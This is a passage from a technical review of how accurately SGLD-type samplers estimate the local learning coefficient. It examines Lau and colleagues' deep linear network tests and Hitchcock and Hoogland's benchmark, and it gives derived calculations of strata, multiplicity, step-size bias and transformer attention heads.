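This works because of the volume law (derived). Let K be the excess loss. If we ignore the pull and the low-loss volume is proportional to ε^λ, then t = nβK has a density proportional to t^(λ−1)e^(−t), so t follows a gamma distribution with mean λ.

When the multiplicity m exceeds 1, the mean is below λ by about (m−1)/log(nβ), a gap that shrinks very slowly as n grows. For example, if the loss is (xy)², both weights lie between −1 and 1, and there are a million examples, a perfect sampler would return about 0.42 at the origin, where λ is 0.5 (derived).

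To approximate the average, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient steps. The chain starts at w*, and each step moves the weights by

(ε/2)(−nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w))

plus Gaussian noise of variance ε in each weight. Here ε is the step size and L_batch is the loss on a small part of the data. The algorithm discards an initial stretch of the chain, averages the remaining minibatch losses and inserts the result in the formula for λ̂.

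The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the chain does not reach its typical loss in time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or the chain diverges. Lau and colleagues check the step size with the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects some proposed steps at random to correct such errors. They recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average indicates that the step size is too large, although their printed advice is to increase the step size in that case.

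Lau and colleagues conjecture that the free energy has the same coefficient with the Gaussian pull as with the ball, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. A constant γ cannot be enough at every minimum (derived), because the Gaussian density is positive on the whole fibre, which makes the coefficient with the pull at most the global one.

### Tests on up to 100 million weights

Furman and Lau point out that the first version of the method, from 2023, recovered known coefficients only in two-dimensional toy models. They extended the tests to deep linear networks in 2024, and Lau and colleagues included the same experiments in the version they published in 2025 at AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference.

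Each network had a random number of layers and random widths, and the entries of its layers were independent standard normal draws. With probability 1/2, a layer was then changed to have a random rank, drawn uniformly from zero to the largest possible. The resulting weights were the known minimum w*. The training inputs had entries between −10 and 10, and the targets were the network's own outputs without noise, so the loss at w* was exactly zero. All chains used γ = 1 and minibatches of 500 examples, and only the last 10% of each chain counted towards the average.

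| Weights (approx.) | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Examples n | Runs | Noise per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 | 0.07 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 | 0.03 |
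| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 | 0.03 |

The last column (derived) is the typical distance that noise alone moves a weight during the run, calculated as the square root of the product of ε and the number of steps. With γ = 1 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the pull needs about 2/(γε), or four million steps, to take full effect. It has little influence over such a short run, so the chains stayed near w* mainly because they were short.

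Lau and colleagues found that the estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely in all six size classes. In a second set of tests, they trained each network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 50,000 steps and estimated the coefficient at the resulting weights. The estimates agreed with Aoyagi's values about as well, even though they now used the same data to find the minimum and to estimate the coefficient there.

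The paper presents the relative errors as plots, without averages. Some chains diverged, and others had low acceptance probabilities, because the step size was tuned only once for each size class. The table lists 545 runs, while the paper's account of computing resources gives 600, including failures. This would fit 100 attempts per class, with 46 failures among the largest networks, but the paper also says that computing resources limited the number of runs. If the failures were mostly in networks with steep losses, the plots show the sampler's performance on the easier cases.

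Furman and Lau also tested small networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. No exact coefficients are available for these networks, so the tests could only check consistency. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, they compared SGLD with MALA on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates agreed, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. This is good evidence that SGLD's use of minibatches and lack of a rejection step did little harm in that network. But both sets of estimates used the same formula at the same temperature, so an error in the formula would affect both.

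The other consistency test used a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by it changes neither the network's function nor the LLC. Furman and Lau varied this number over eight orders of magnitude and found the estimate constant up to statistical error. To avoid extremely small steps, they manually set a preconditioner, which gives each layer its own step size. When a preconditioner matches the rescaling exactly, the new chain is a rescaled copy of the old one apart from the pull (derived). The test therefore provides little evidence about SGLD without such a preconditioner.

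### The right answer at the tested minima

Both papers mention that the global coefficient may differ from the local one at w*. Lau and colleagues write that they don't expect the values to differ much between minima, but aren't certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the global value "a lower bound on the ground truth".

The bound is exact at every minimum on a largest component. If r equals the smallest width, the fibre is smooth and the bound is exact on all of it.

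The global coefficient is not exact, for example, at a minimum with three 3×3 layers where W_1 has rank 1 and the other two are invertible. Only one layer is singular, so λ has its maximum value of 9/2, while the global coefficient for a target of rank 1 is 4. A perfect estimate at this minimum would therefore look 12.5% too high when compared with the global coefficient.

In the experiments, whether w* lies on the lowest stratum depends on the random widths and ranks. If the rank reduction has no preferred directions, the kernels and images of different layers should be in general position. In that case, each partial product has the smallest rank among its layers, and r is the smallest layer rank in the network. Then w* lies on the lowest stratum only if all layers have rank r, which is rare when half of them keep their full rank.

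Three two-layer networks, each a possible draw from the smallest size class, show how the comparison can turn out (derived). Their values are certain because the proof of the local formula covers every two-layer network.

| Widths | rank W_1 | rank W_2 | Global coefficient | True λ at w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 25 | 5 | 25 | 237.5 | 250 |
| 20, 45, 25 | 5 | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| 20, 30, 25 | 5 | 10 | 237.5 | 237.5 |

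In the first network, the reference is too low, so a correct estimate would look 5.3% too high. Widening the hidden layer to 45 removes the gap, because the global coefficient rises to 250. Lowering the rank of W_2 to 10 also removes it by placing w* on a largest component.

The experiments therefore mix exact and inexact reference values. Two-layer networks keep both layers unchanged at least a quarter of the time, and then r equals the smallest width. Ten-layer networks keep every layer unchanged about one time in a thousand. Reducing a layer doesn't always lower r below the smallest width, so the reference value is exact more often than all layers stay unchanged. The papers give the ranges of the random draws but not the individual networks, so readers can't calculate the share of reference values that are exact.

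For equal widths, the ratio of the true value to the reference is always less than 2. Many of these gaps would be hard to see on logarithmic axes spanning several orders of magnitude. The tests show that the estimator gives values of roughly the right size in networks whose parameter counts are far larger than λ. They are weaker evidence that it is accurate to within a few percent, because at a minimum where the reference is too low, an estimate that matches it is also too low.

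This also affects Lau and colleagues' advice on tuning, which they base largely on their experience with deep linear networks. They state that running too many steps will not reduce accuracy, but it could at the 3×3 minimum with λ = 9/2 (derived). Let this minimum, w*, have W_1 = diag(1,0,0), with W_2 and W_3 identity matrices. Changing W_2 to diag(1,1,0) gives another minimum, at distance 1, where λ = 4. With γ = 1, the Gaussian factor there is still 61% of its value at w*. For large n, a chain that ran long enough would spend most of its time near such minima, and its estimate would approach 4. A chain as short as those in the experiments would usually remain near w*, where the correct value is 9/2.

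### Where training ends

The second set of tests used minima that SGD had found, so their true values depend on which stratum training reaches. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They call the layers balanced if

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers.

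The difference between the two sides stays constant under gradient flow, whatever the data. Layers that start balanced therefore stay balanced, including in the limit.

A balanced minimum always lies on the lowest stratum (derived). A matrix M has the same rank as MᵀM and MMᵀ, so the balance condition forces neighbouring layers to have equal rank. For two layers, the product W satisfies

WWᵀ = W_2W_1W_1ᵀW_2ᵀ = W_2W_2ᵀW_2W_2ᵀ = (W_2W_2ᵀ)².

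Repeating the substitution for N layers gives WWᵀ = (W_NW_Nᵀ)^N, an identity that Bah and colleagues use. Taking powers of W_NW_Nᵀ does not change its rank, so W_N has the same rank as W, which is r at a minimum of the loss. Every layer then has rank r, so no partial product can have a higher rank. None can have a lower rank either, because the full product W has rank r. The reference used in the tests is therefore exact at a balanced minimum, for any widths.

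Training need not end at a minimum. Bah and colleagues prove that if the inputs span the whole input space, gradient flow converges to a critical point from any starting point. With two layers, almost every starting point leads to a global minimum. With more layers, they prove only that for almost every starting point, the limiting product is the best approximation of some rank k, which could be too low for the target. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) addresses finite steps. A gradient step of size η changes the difference W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ only by terms of order η² (derived), so balance holds approximately for small steps. Lau and colleagues also used momentum, which reuses earlier gradients and disturbs the balance further.

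Random starts are not exactly balanced. Wendin and Altafini (2025) review the known results on them in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. When training starts near the origin, the layers have nearly identical singular values during training and at the end, and the network learns the target's singular values one after another, beginning with the largest. When training starts far from the origin, the network learns all the singular values at once and faster, and the limit within the fibre depends on the start.

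When all widths equal d, the constant differences give more information about the final ranks (derived). Let C_j = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ at the start, and suppose it has p positive and q negative eigenvalues. Since C_j does not change, W_{j+1} must have rank at least p at the end, and W_j must have rank at least q. If all layers start with independent standard normal entries, p and q both average d/2. Multiplying all these entries by a common small factor does not change this, because the eigenvalues keep their signs. When the target's rank is far below d/2, gradient flow from such a start typically ends outside the lowest stratum. If the initial entries are very small, the extra singular values are tiny, so the endpoint is close to the lowest stratum and sampling may not detect the difference.

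For two layers with target zero, these bounds determine the stratum. The final ranks of W_1 and W_2 are exactly q and p, and

λ = (d² − pq)/2

for almost every start (derived). At width 10, an even split of the signs gives 37.5, which is the global coefficient, and a split of 4 and 6 gives 38. If W_2 starts much larger than W_1, all ten eigenvalues are positive. W_2 then stays invertible, W_1 goes to zero, and λ is 50, the largest value on the fibre. In deeper networks, the bounds leave several strata possible.

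Lau and colleagues do not state how they initialised the networks they trained with SGD. The global coefficient would be a good reference if the initial weights were small, but the true value could be higher than that if they were larger. The close agreement in this second set of tests does not establish which stratum SGD reached.

Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate while training networks from small random weights. The networks had five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of constant width. The target was ten times the diagonal matrix with entries 1 to 5. At each checkpoint, they replaced the training targets with the network's current outputs, so that the current weights became a minimum. As the network learned one singular value after another, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, both in steps.

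The exact LLC should not have risen (derived). A product of random Gaussian layers has rank 5 with probability one if the hidden width is at least 5, and there is no reason for it to lose rank exactly during training. The rank therefore equals the smallest width at every checkpoint, and λ = 5·(5 + 5 − 5)/2 = 12.5 throughout. Treating the singular values that the network has not yet learned as zero does not explain the rise either, because for hidden widths of at least 10, the global coefficient is 12.5 for every target rank from 0 to 5. The rising estimates probably reflect how steep the loss is at the scale the sampler explores. Each chain had only 100 steps, and where the unlearned singular values are tiny, the loss may rise too slowly to reach its typical value in that time.

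## How do samplers perform at more and less degenerate points?

To compare samplers at different minima of a deep linear network, researchers need minima whose local learning coefficient they can calculate exactly. In the first version of their benchmark, from July 2025, Hitchcock and Hoogland drew minima in much the same way as Lau and colleagues, and used the global coefficient as the true local value at each one. In the revised version (copy dated August 2026), they first chose a rank pattern and then built a minimum with that pattern.

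### Building a minimum with a known coefficient

The construction starts from partial permutation matrices, which have at most one 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A list of such layers is a lace diagram in matrix form, so one can read off the rank of every partial product and calculate λ from the ranks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland disguise the zeros and ones with a random change of basis, given by an invertible matrix P_i for each space, which leaves the rank pattern and λ unchanged. Each P_i is the product of two random orthogonal matrices with a diagonal matrix between them. The diagonal entries are e^t, with t uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, so the singular values of P_i lie between 0.61 and 1.65. The inner P_i cancel in a partial product, so its non-zero singular values lie between 1/e and e, however many layers it spans (derived). In Lau and colleagues' tests, where the layers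 had independent standard normal entries, the size of the product grew quickly with width and depth.

The benchmark has two kinds of test points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland call special and generic parameters. For a special point, they draw the depth, the width d and a rank r between 0 and d/2, and make every layer the same diagonal matrix with r ones. All partial products then have rank r, so the point lies on the lowest stratum, and Aoyagi's theorem gives λ. If r is zero, every layer is zero in any basis, so the special point is the origin.

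For a generic point, they draw a separate rank between 1 and d for each layer and shuffle the rows and columns of each diagonal matrix at random. If the product of the layers is zero, they draw again. They calculate λ at these points with the local formula.

### Generic points are not typical points

The benchmark's "generic" points are usually on lower strata (derived), so they are not generic in the usual algebraic-geometry sense of lying outside some smaller exceptional set. Almost every point of a component is on its maximal stratum, where the rank losses of the layers add up to exactly δ. For example, if two layers of width 20 both have rank 15, each leaves five of the 20 hidden coordinates unused. The point is on a maximal stratum only if these two sets of five do not overlap, which has a probability of 19% for random sets. When the two ranks add up to d or less, the point cannot be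 on a maximal stratum, because the construction excludes a zero product.

Generic points do not always have a higher λ either. With two layers, λ takes its smallest value on the fibre whenever the larger layer rank is at most (d + r)/2. If the layers are wide and have random ranks, this holds for about 39% of generic points (derived). On average, λ in wide two-layer networks is about 87% of its maximum, d²/2, at generic points and about 85% at special ones (derived). The names "generic" and "special" therefore describe how Hitchcock and Hoogland build a point, and are only a rough guide to how degenerate it is.

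### The samplers and the settings

The benchmark compares five samplers. Plain SGLD uses one step size for all weights. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD divides each weight's step size by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so weights with large gradients get smaller step sizes. An Adam-like version of SGLD also does this, and replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights momentum, which friction reduces and random noise replenishes. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) adjusts the friction during the run to keep the momentum at the intended level.

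All chains start at the known minimum. Each experiment has 100 learning problems, with a million examples per problem, minibatches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps, and the estimate uses only the last 5,000. In the first version, Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain per problem because they preferred to use their computing time for more architectures.

The experiments compare special and generic points only in small networks, with two to five layers and widths from 5 to 50, because the method for computing λ at generic points does not scale. They also include four larger classes of networks, with roughly 100,000, one million, 10 million and 100 million weights, but only at special points.

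Existing theory does not predict how well the samplers perform. The usual convergence theorems for SGLD require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that, for inputs from a continuous distribution, the loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N with probability one. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, so the requirement fails for every network with more than one layer.

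### Results in small and large networks

In the small networks, the estimates of every sampler varied more at special points than at generic ones. The samplers differed in the direction of their errors:

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with a wide spread | Accurate, similar to SGHMC and SGNHT |
| RMSProp SGLD | Roughly accurate or slightly too high | Systematically too high |
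| Adam-like SGLD | Roughly accurate or slightly too high | Systematically too high |
| SGHMC | Accurate | Accurate, with a smaller spread |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate, with a smaller spread |

Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across both kinds of points. They have no explanation for the two adaptive samplers' high estimates at generic points. They mention no systematic overestimate by these samplers at special points in their discussion, but describe a mild one in their figure captions. They plot estimates against true values without giving average errors, so the findings are qualitative.

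The ranking changed in networks with one million weights or more, where the adaptive samplers gave the best combination of low average error and low spread at special points and worked over a wider range of step sizes. Their lead was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million, and it was less clear which samplers did best at 100,000 weights.

The first version gives more detail on how the samplers fail. SGLD reached an average error near zero only at step sizes where a significant share of its runs diverged. When the step size was too large, RMSProp SGLD failed abruptly, giving estimates orders of magnitude above half the number of weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this as an advantage, because a user who does not know the true value can still see that something is wrong. The Adam-like sampler became inaccurate gradually, and its loss curves showed no obvious sign of the problem.

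They also measured how often a sampler orders two networks correctly by LLC, since many applications only need to know whether the LLC rises or falls. The adaptive samplers did better here too. However, many pairs are easy to order because λ depends so strongly on width. At a special point, λ lies between d²/4 and about 15d²/32, so a network at least 37% wider than another always has the larger coefficient (derived). For widths drawn uniformly between 500 and 3,000, the range of the largest class in the first version, width alone determines the order of 63% of pairs, so an estimator that measured only width would score well. It is harder to tell whether the LLC rises or falls as one network trains, because its width does not change.

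### Can multiplicity explain the low estimates?

Hitchcock and Hoogland describe special points as having multiplicity greater than one. Such a multiplicity lowers the estimate even for a perfect sampler, so it is a plausible explanation for SGLD's low values.

The volume law gives the size of the effect (derived). For large s, the integral of e^(−sK) over a neighbourhood of the minimum is proportional to s^(−λ)(log s)^(m−1). The average of sK under the corresponding distribution is minus the derivative of the logarithm of this integral with respect to log s, which is

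λ − (m−1)/log s.

The sampler uses s = nβ. For a million examples, nβ is about 72,000 and its logarithm is 11.2, so the estimate falls by about (m−1)/11.

By Aoyagi's formula, the multiplicity m of a special point in a network of equal widths satisfies m − 1 = a(N − a), where a is the remainder when δ is divided by N. When a = 0, m is 1 and the estimate has no such shift. This happens for about one in N randomly drawn ranks. If depths from two to five are equally likely, about 32% of the special points in the small networks have multiplicity one (derived).

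At the other special points, the shift is too small to matter much. With at most five layers, m − 1 is at most 6, so the estimate falls by at most 0.54. For five layers of width 5 and a target of rank 2, where λ = 11, this is an error of 5%. At width 50, λ is at least 750 and the error is below 0.1%. With forty layers, m − 1 can reach 400 and the shift can reach 36, but at a width of at least 500 the shift is still less than 0.06% of λ. These figures use only the leading term, which becomes unreliable when m is large.

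The shift can be larger if the sampler explores only a small region. For the loss (xy)², where λ is 0.5, a perfect sampler's estimate is about 0.42 if the weights stay between −1 and 1, but about 0.25 if they stay between −0.1 and 0.1 (derived). In the smaller region, the short run affects the estimate more than the multiplicity does.

In two-layer networks, every minimum where the larger layer rank is at most (d + r)/2 has the same λ and m as the special points of its fibre (derived). So if a sampler is less accurate at the special points than at these other minima, neither λ nor m can be the cause.

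### Flat blocks and the length of the run

The loss can have different shapes around minima with the same λ and m. Consider a two-layer network of width 50 with a target of rank 12. Both layers have rank 12 at a special point and rank 25 at some other minima in the same fibre. At both kinds of minima, λ is 1,069.5 and m is 1. Directions in which the loss rises quadratically contribute half the rank of the Hessian to λ, which is 528 at the special point and 937.5 (derived) at the rank-25 minima. The rest of λ comes from directions in which the loss is flatter, and a sampler has to travel further before it detects them.

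In a deeper network the distance is greater. Take five layers of width 50 and a target of rank 10, for which λ at a special point is 930 and m is 1. Quadratic directions contribute 450. The remaining 480 comes from a 40×40 block in each layer. In suitable coordinates, all five blocks are zero at the minimum and the loss depends on their product. Suppose that the block entries are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and that the inputs are uniform between −10 and 10, as in the first version of the benchmark. On average the blocks add

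nβ · (100/3) · 40⁶ · s¹⁰

to the estimate. This equals 480 when s is about 0.047, but at s = 0.03 it is only about 6 (derived). A chain that stops slightly too early therefore misses almost the whole contribution of the blocks and returns only about half of λ.

In these flat directions, SGLD moves mainly by its own noise, which gives each weight a standard deviation of √(εT) after T steps of size ε. To reach a standard deviation of 0.047 in 50,000 steps, ε must be at least 4 × 10⁻⁸. The steep directions set the upper limit on ε, because SGLD becomes unstable when ε exceeds four divided by the curvature. Their curvature in nβL is about 2.4 × 10⁷ before the random change of basis, which gives a limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The largest usable step size is only about four times the smallest. For a two-layer network with the same width and target rank, it is more than 300 times the smallest (derived).

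The calculation treats the blocks as free to move, so it gives orders of magnitude rather than exact limits. It does fit Hitchcock and Hoogland's observation that raising SGLD's step size at special points brought little improvement and more numerical failures.

Adaptive step sizes only partly solve this problem. After the random rotations, each weight contributes to both steep and flat directions, so a separate step size for each weight cannot treat the two kinds of directions very differently (derived). More of the adaptive samplers' advantage may come from adjusting to differences between networks. The steepest curvature in a forty-layer network is roughly twenty times that in a two-layer network, but the benchmark applies the same nominal step size to every network in a class. RMSProp SGLD automatically takes smaller steps where gradients are larger. Plain SGLD might do better with separate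 tuning for each network.

### Step sizes chosen with the answer in hand

To compare special and generic points, Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size with the best average accuracy, judged against the known learning coefficients. They tuned separately for the two kinds of points, although every sampler except SGHMC ended up with the same step size for both. The results therefore show how accurate a sampler can be with good tuning, but not that someone who didn't know the true value would find that tuning.

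Such users have to rely on other signs. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), a later paper that measures how neural networks respond to changes in their data, is one example. It uses RMSProp SGLD, chooses the settings by trying many values of ε, nβ and γ at several stages of training, and then checks the loss curves of the sampling runs.

Tuning for average accuracy can also make two errors cancel, because a run that is too short gives a low estimate, as in the five-layer example, and a step that is too large gives a high one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the SGLD estimator is probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, and leaves open whether one can quantify this bias.

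For a one-layer network with independent inputs of equal variance, the bias has a simple form (derived). An unbiased sampler would obtain 1/2 from each quadratic direction. SGLD obtains about

½ / (1 − q), where q = (εH/4)(1 + d/b).

Here H is the curvature of nβL and b is the number of examples in a minibatch. Minibatch noise contributes the factor 1 + d/b. When b = 500, this factor is 1.1 at width 50 and 5 at width 2,000, so the noise adds little to the bias in the small networks but a lot in the large ones. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) also reports that minibatch noise biased SGLD, in tests on least-squares regression and a nonlinear problem, and that the bias vanished at sufficiently large batch sizes.

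For SGLD and both adaptive samplers, the estimates were higher relative to the true values at generic points than at special ones. SGLD went from too low at special points to accurate at generic ones, and the adaptive samplers went from roughly accurate to too high. The two errors could explain this pattern if quadratic directions usually contribute more to λ at generic points, as in the two-layer example, because the upward error would then have more weight there and the downward error less. One difficulty is that separate tuning should have led to a smaller step size at generic points, though it may not have if the step sizes that Hitchcock and Hoogland tried were far apart. Repeating the test with more closely spaced step sizes and longer chains would help to decide whether the explanation is right.

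There is reason for caution about SGHMC and SGNHT, the two samplers that did best in small networks, because the gradient in their printed update rules has a factor of 1/2 that does not match the noise (derived). With the friction set to 1, for example, the SGHMC rule becomes SGLD with noise of twice the correct variance, and a chain that followed it to equilibrium with small steps would return about 2λ. The printed rule for adjusting the friction in SGNHT also uses the length of the momentum vector where the standard method uses its squared length. These may be misprints that do not appear in the code. If the code does follow the printed rules, the accurate estimates depend on a step size that compensates for the wrong temperature.

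### No two points from the same fibre

Each learning problem has its own depth, width, target rank and change of basis, so the benchmark compares special points of some networks with generic points of others. It never compares two minima of the same loss.

Target ranks differ systematically between special and generic points. At special points, the rank averages about d/4 at every depth. At generic points in an N-layer network, it averages about d/2^N before redrawing to exclude zero products. The two averages agree for two layers, but for five layers the generic average is about d/32 (derived). Some of the difference in sampler performance between the groups could therefore come from the targets instead of the position on the fibre.

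The spread of the estimates has a similar problem, because with one chain per network it combines sampling noise with differences between networks. In equilibrium, the scaled loss nβK at a point with m = 1 has a standard deviation of about √λ, which is only 3% of its mean when λ is 1,000 (derived). Averaging over many steps reduces this further. A wide spread among networks of that size would therefore point to chains that have not reached equilibrium, or to errors that differ between networks. Running several chains at a single point would separate these causes from sampling noise.

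A small change to the construction would allow a paired test. For a given width, depth and rank, one can choose two lists of partial permutation matrices with different rank patterns but the same product, and apply the same change of basis to both. Both points are minima of the same loss, so any difference between the estimates comes from the point and the sampler. The two minima of the width-50 network with a target of rank 12 would be a useful first pair, since a correct estimator should return 1,069.5 at both.

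## What can a test on deep linear networks show about other networks?

In a deep linear network, minima are degenerate because flat valleys cross or because changes of basis leave the product unchanged. In other networks, the loss can also rise more slowly than a quadratic as you move away from a valley, at every point along it. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover this case. They take λ to be half the local codimension at every test point, but for a general model this is only an upper bound.

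### Degeneracy that the benchmark lacks

The loss x⁴ is the simplest example of a loss whose λ differs from half the codimension of its set of minima: λ is 1/4 and half the codimension is 1/2. No components of the set of minima cross at x = 0, but the loss rises more slowly than quadratically as x moves away from 0. A deep linear network's loss never rises this slowly in directions leaving a component of the fibre at a typical point. A program could get every answer in the benchmark right by computing codimensions from ranks, without evaluating the loss, but taking half the codimension for x⁴ would give twice the correct λ.

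A small change to the width-one network produces the missing kind of degeneracy. If the hidden unit raises its input to the power s, the network computes b(ax)^s instead of bax. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* shows that for a zero target and s ≥ 2, the learning coefficient is 1/(2s). The fibre still consists of the two axes, so half its codimension is 1/2. The learning coefficient has this lower value along the whole axis a = 0, where the loss behaves like a^(2s), and not only where the axes cross (derived).

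The same paper gives an upper bound on λ for larger polynomial networks. Under a non-degeneracy condition on the weights, λ is at most (D + h)/4, where D is the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group and h is the rank of the Hessian. Each of the h quadratic directions contributes 1/2 to this bound, and each of the other D − h directions contributes 1/4. If the symmetries account for the whole fibre near the minimum, D is the local codimension, so λ is less than half the codimension whenever h < D (derived).

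Common activation functions have a similar effect. Consider a network with output a_1 tanh(b_1x) + a_2 tanh(b_2x) and target zero, at the minimum where a = (1, 2) and b = (0, 0). Without the tanh, the output would be (a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)x, and moving b to (−2t, t) would leave both the output and the loss at zero. With the tanh, the linear terms still cancel, but the cubic terms leave an output of about 2t³x³, so the loss rises very slowly, at order t⁶. The minima near this point have codimension 2, and the loss is quadratic in one direction away from them and sixth-order in the other. Therefore λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, while half the codimension is 1 (derived).

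Some of the degeneracy in nonlinear networks also occurs in deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that ReLU units active on every input behave linearly, so the layers around them have the same symmetries as a deep linear network. Results from the benchmark are most relevant to these parts of a network.

### Telling two minima of one network apart

An estimator can rank networks of different widths well even if it can't distinguish two minima of the same network. For widths from 500 to 3,000, λ can vary by a factor of more than 36 between networks, but it varies by a factor of less than 2 between the minima of one network whose widths are all equal.

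A sharper test can use the points A and B, the two minima with equal layer ranks but different coefficients (derived). Replacing each 1 in their matrices with a 10×10 identity matrix and each 0 with a 10×10 zero matrix gives two minima of a network with three 30×30 layers, 2,700 weights and target zero.

| | A enlarged | B enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of W_1, W_2, W_3 | 20, 20, 10 | 20, 20, 10 |
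| Rank of W_2W_1 | 20 | 10 |
| Rank of W_3W_2 | 0 | 10 |
| Half the Hessian rank | 300 | 250 |
| λ | 337.5 | 300 |
| m | 1 | 1 |

These values don't depend on the unproved part of the local formula. At A, elimination reduces the loss to 600 squares plus the squared norm of a product of two free 10×10 matrices, which contributes 37.5 to the learning coefficient. At B, it leaves 500 squares plus the squared norm of a product of a 20×10 and a 10×10 matrix, which contributes 50. Aoyagi and Watanabe's two-layer theorem gives both contributions and the multiplicities.

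The two points compute the same function, and their weights have the same norm. An estimator that depended only on the function, the norm, the layer ranks and the number of weights would return the same value at both points. Counting quadratic directions would give 300 and 250, which puts the points in the right order but gives the wrong values, so the test should check the values as well as the order. Both multiplicities are 1, so logarithmic factors can't explain a discrepancy.

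The step size would have to be chosen carefully because the coefficients at the two points differ by only 12.5%. Suppose the inputs are uniform between −10 and 10 and there are a million examples, as in the earlier calculation. The weights in the flat blocks then need a standard deviation of about 0.01. With a step size of 10⁻⁸, noise alone gives them a standard deviation of 0.022 in 50,000 steps. The bias formula for quadratic directions suggests that this step size would raise the estimates by less than 2%. A step size of 10⁻⁷ would raise them by about 20%, which is more than the difference between the two points (derived).

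### Attention heads in a small transformer

Hitchcock and Hoogland checked whether one of their findings also holds for a language model. They trained a transformer with four attention layers and no other hidden layers on the Pile, a large collection of text. Each layer had eight attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. At several stages of training, they estimated the LLC of individual heads, varying only that head's weights and keeping all others fixed. They compared plain SGLD with RMSProp SGLD at four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ and present results for one head in the third layer.

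RMSProp SGLD gave more consistent curves of the LLC over training, and the loss jumped less often during sampling. When the step size was too large, RMSProp SGLD failed with numerical errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland write that SGLD could instead return plausible but inaccurate values without an obvious warning.

Nobody knows the true LLC of these heads, so the comparison measures how stable the estimates are. An estimate that changes substantially with the step size must be wrong at some step sizes, which is good evidence against plain SGLD at these settings. But a stable estimate can still be biased. In the small deep linear networks, both adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC at generic points.

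Estimates can also show a consistent pattern across step sizes but depend on another setting. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment that varied γ, the strength of the pull towards the starting point, for a fixed trained model. The estimated LLC changed log-linearly with γ at several step sizes. The true LLC does not depend on γ, so most of these estimates must have been wrong.

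The estimator's theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the expected loss. During training, a head's weights may be far from one, even when the loss is treated as a function of those weights alone. The estimate can still be a useful measure of the loss near those weights, but it need not equal any learning coefficient.

An attention head contains two small linear networks (derived), because its query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, and so do its value and output matrices. In this transformer each matrix has 256 × 32 entries, so a head has 32,768 weights, excluding biases. If the matrices have full rank, changes of basis in the two 32-dimensional hidden spaces give 2,048 flat directions. At a minimum of the loss, λ and any accurate estimate of it are therefore at most (32,768 − 2,048)/2 = 15,360. Deep linear networks are a good model for these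 symmetries, but not for the softmax function that turns the query–key product into attention weights. The softmax's effect on the loss could lower λ further.

### What convergence theorems assume

For networks whose learning coefficient is unknown, a convergence theorem could give a reason to trust a sampler. The standard theorems for SGLD don't cover deep linear networks with more than one layer, because the loss of an N-layer network has degree 2N in the weights and its gradient grows faster than the theorems allow.

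Fast-growing gradients can make a discretised sampler diverge. For a density proportional to exp(−cx⁴), one step without noise takes x to x(1 − 2εcx²). If |x| is greater than 1/√(εc), the step overshoots zero and lands further away on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more. Noise will take a long enough chain into this region (derived). Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem of Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden that the basic Langevin algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. A short chain that starts at a minimum may never get far enough from it to diverge, so a sampler can still give useful estimates.

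Some modified Langevin algorithms have better guarantees. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) proves a convergence rate for a "tamed" algorithm, which limits the size of large gradient steps. The proof's conditions allow non-convex losses and gradients that grow faster than linearly. *Contractive kinetic Langevin samplers beyond global Lipschitz continuity* (2025) pursues a similar extension for samplers with momentum. Neither paper's results cover the plain SGLD used in the benchmark.

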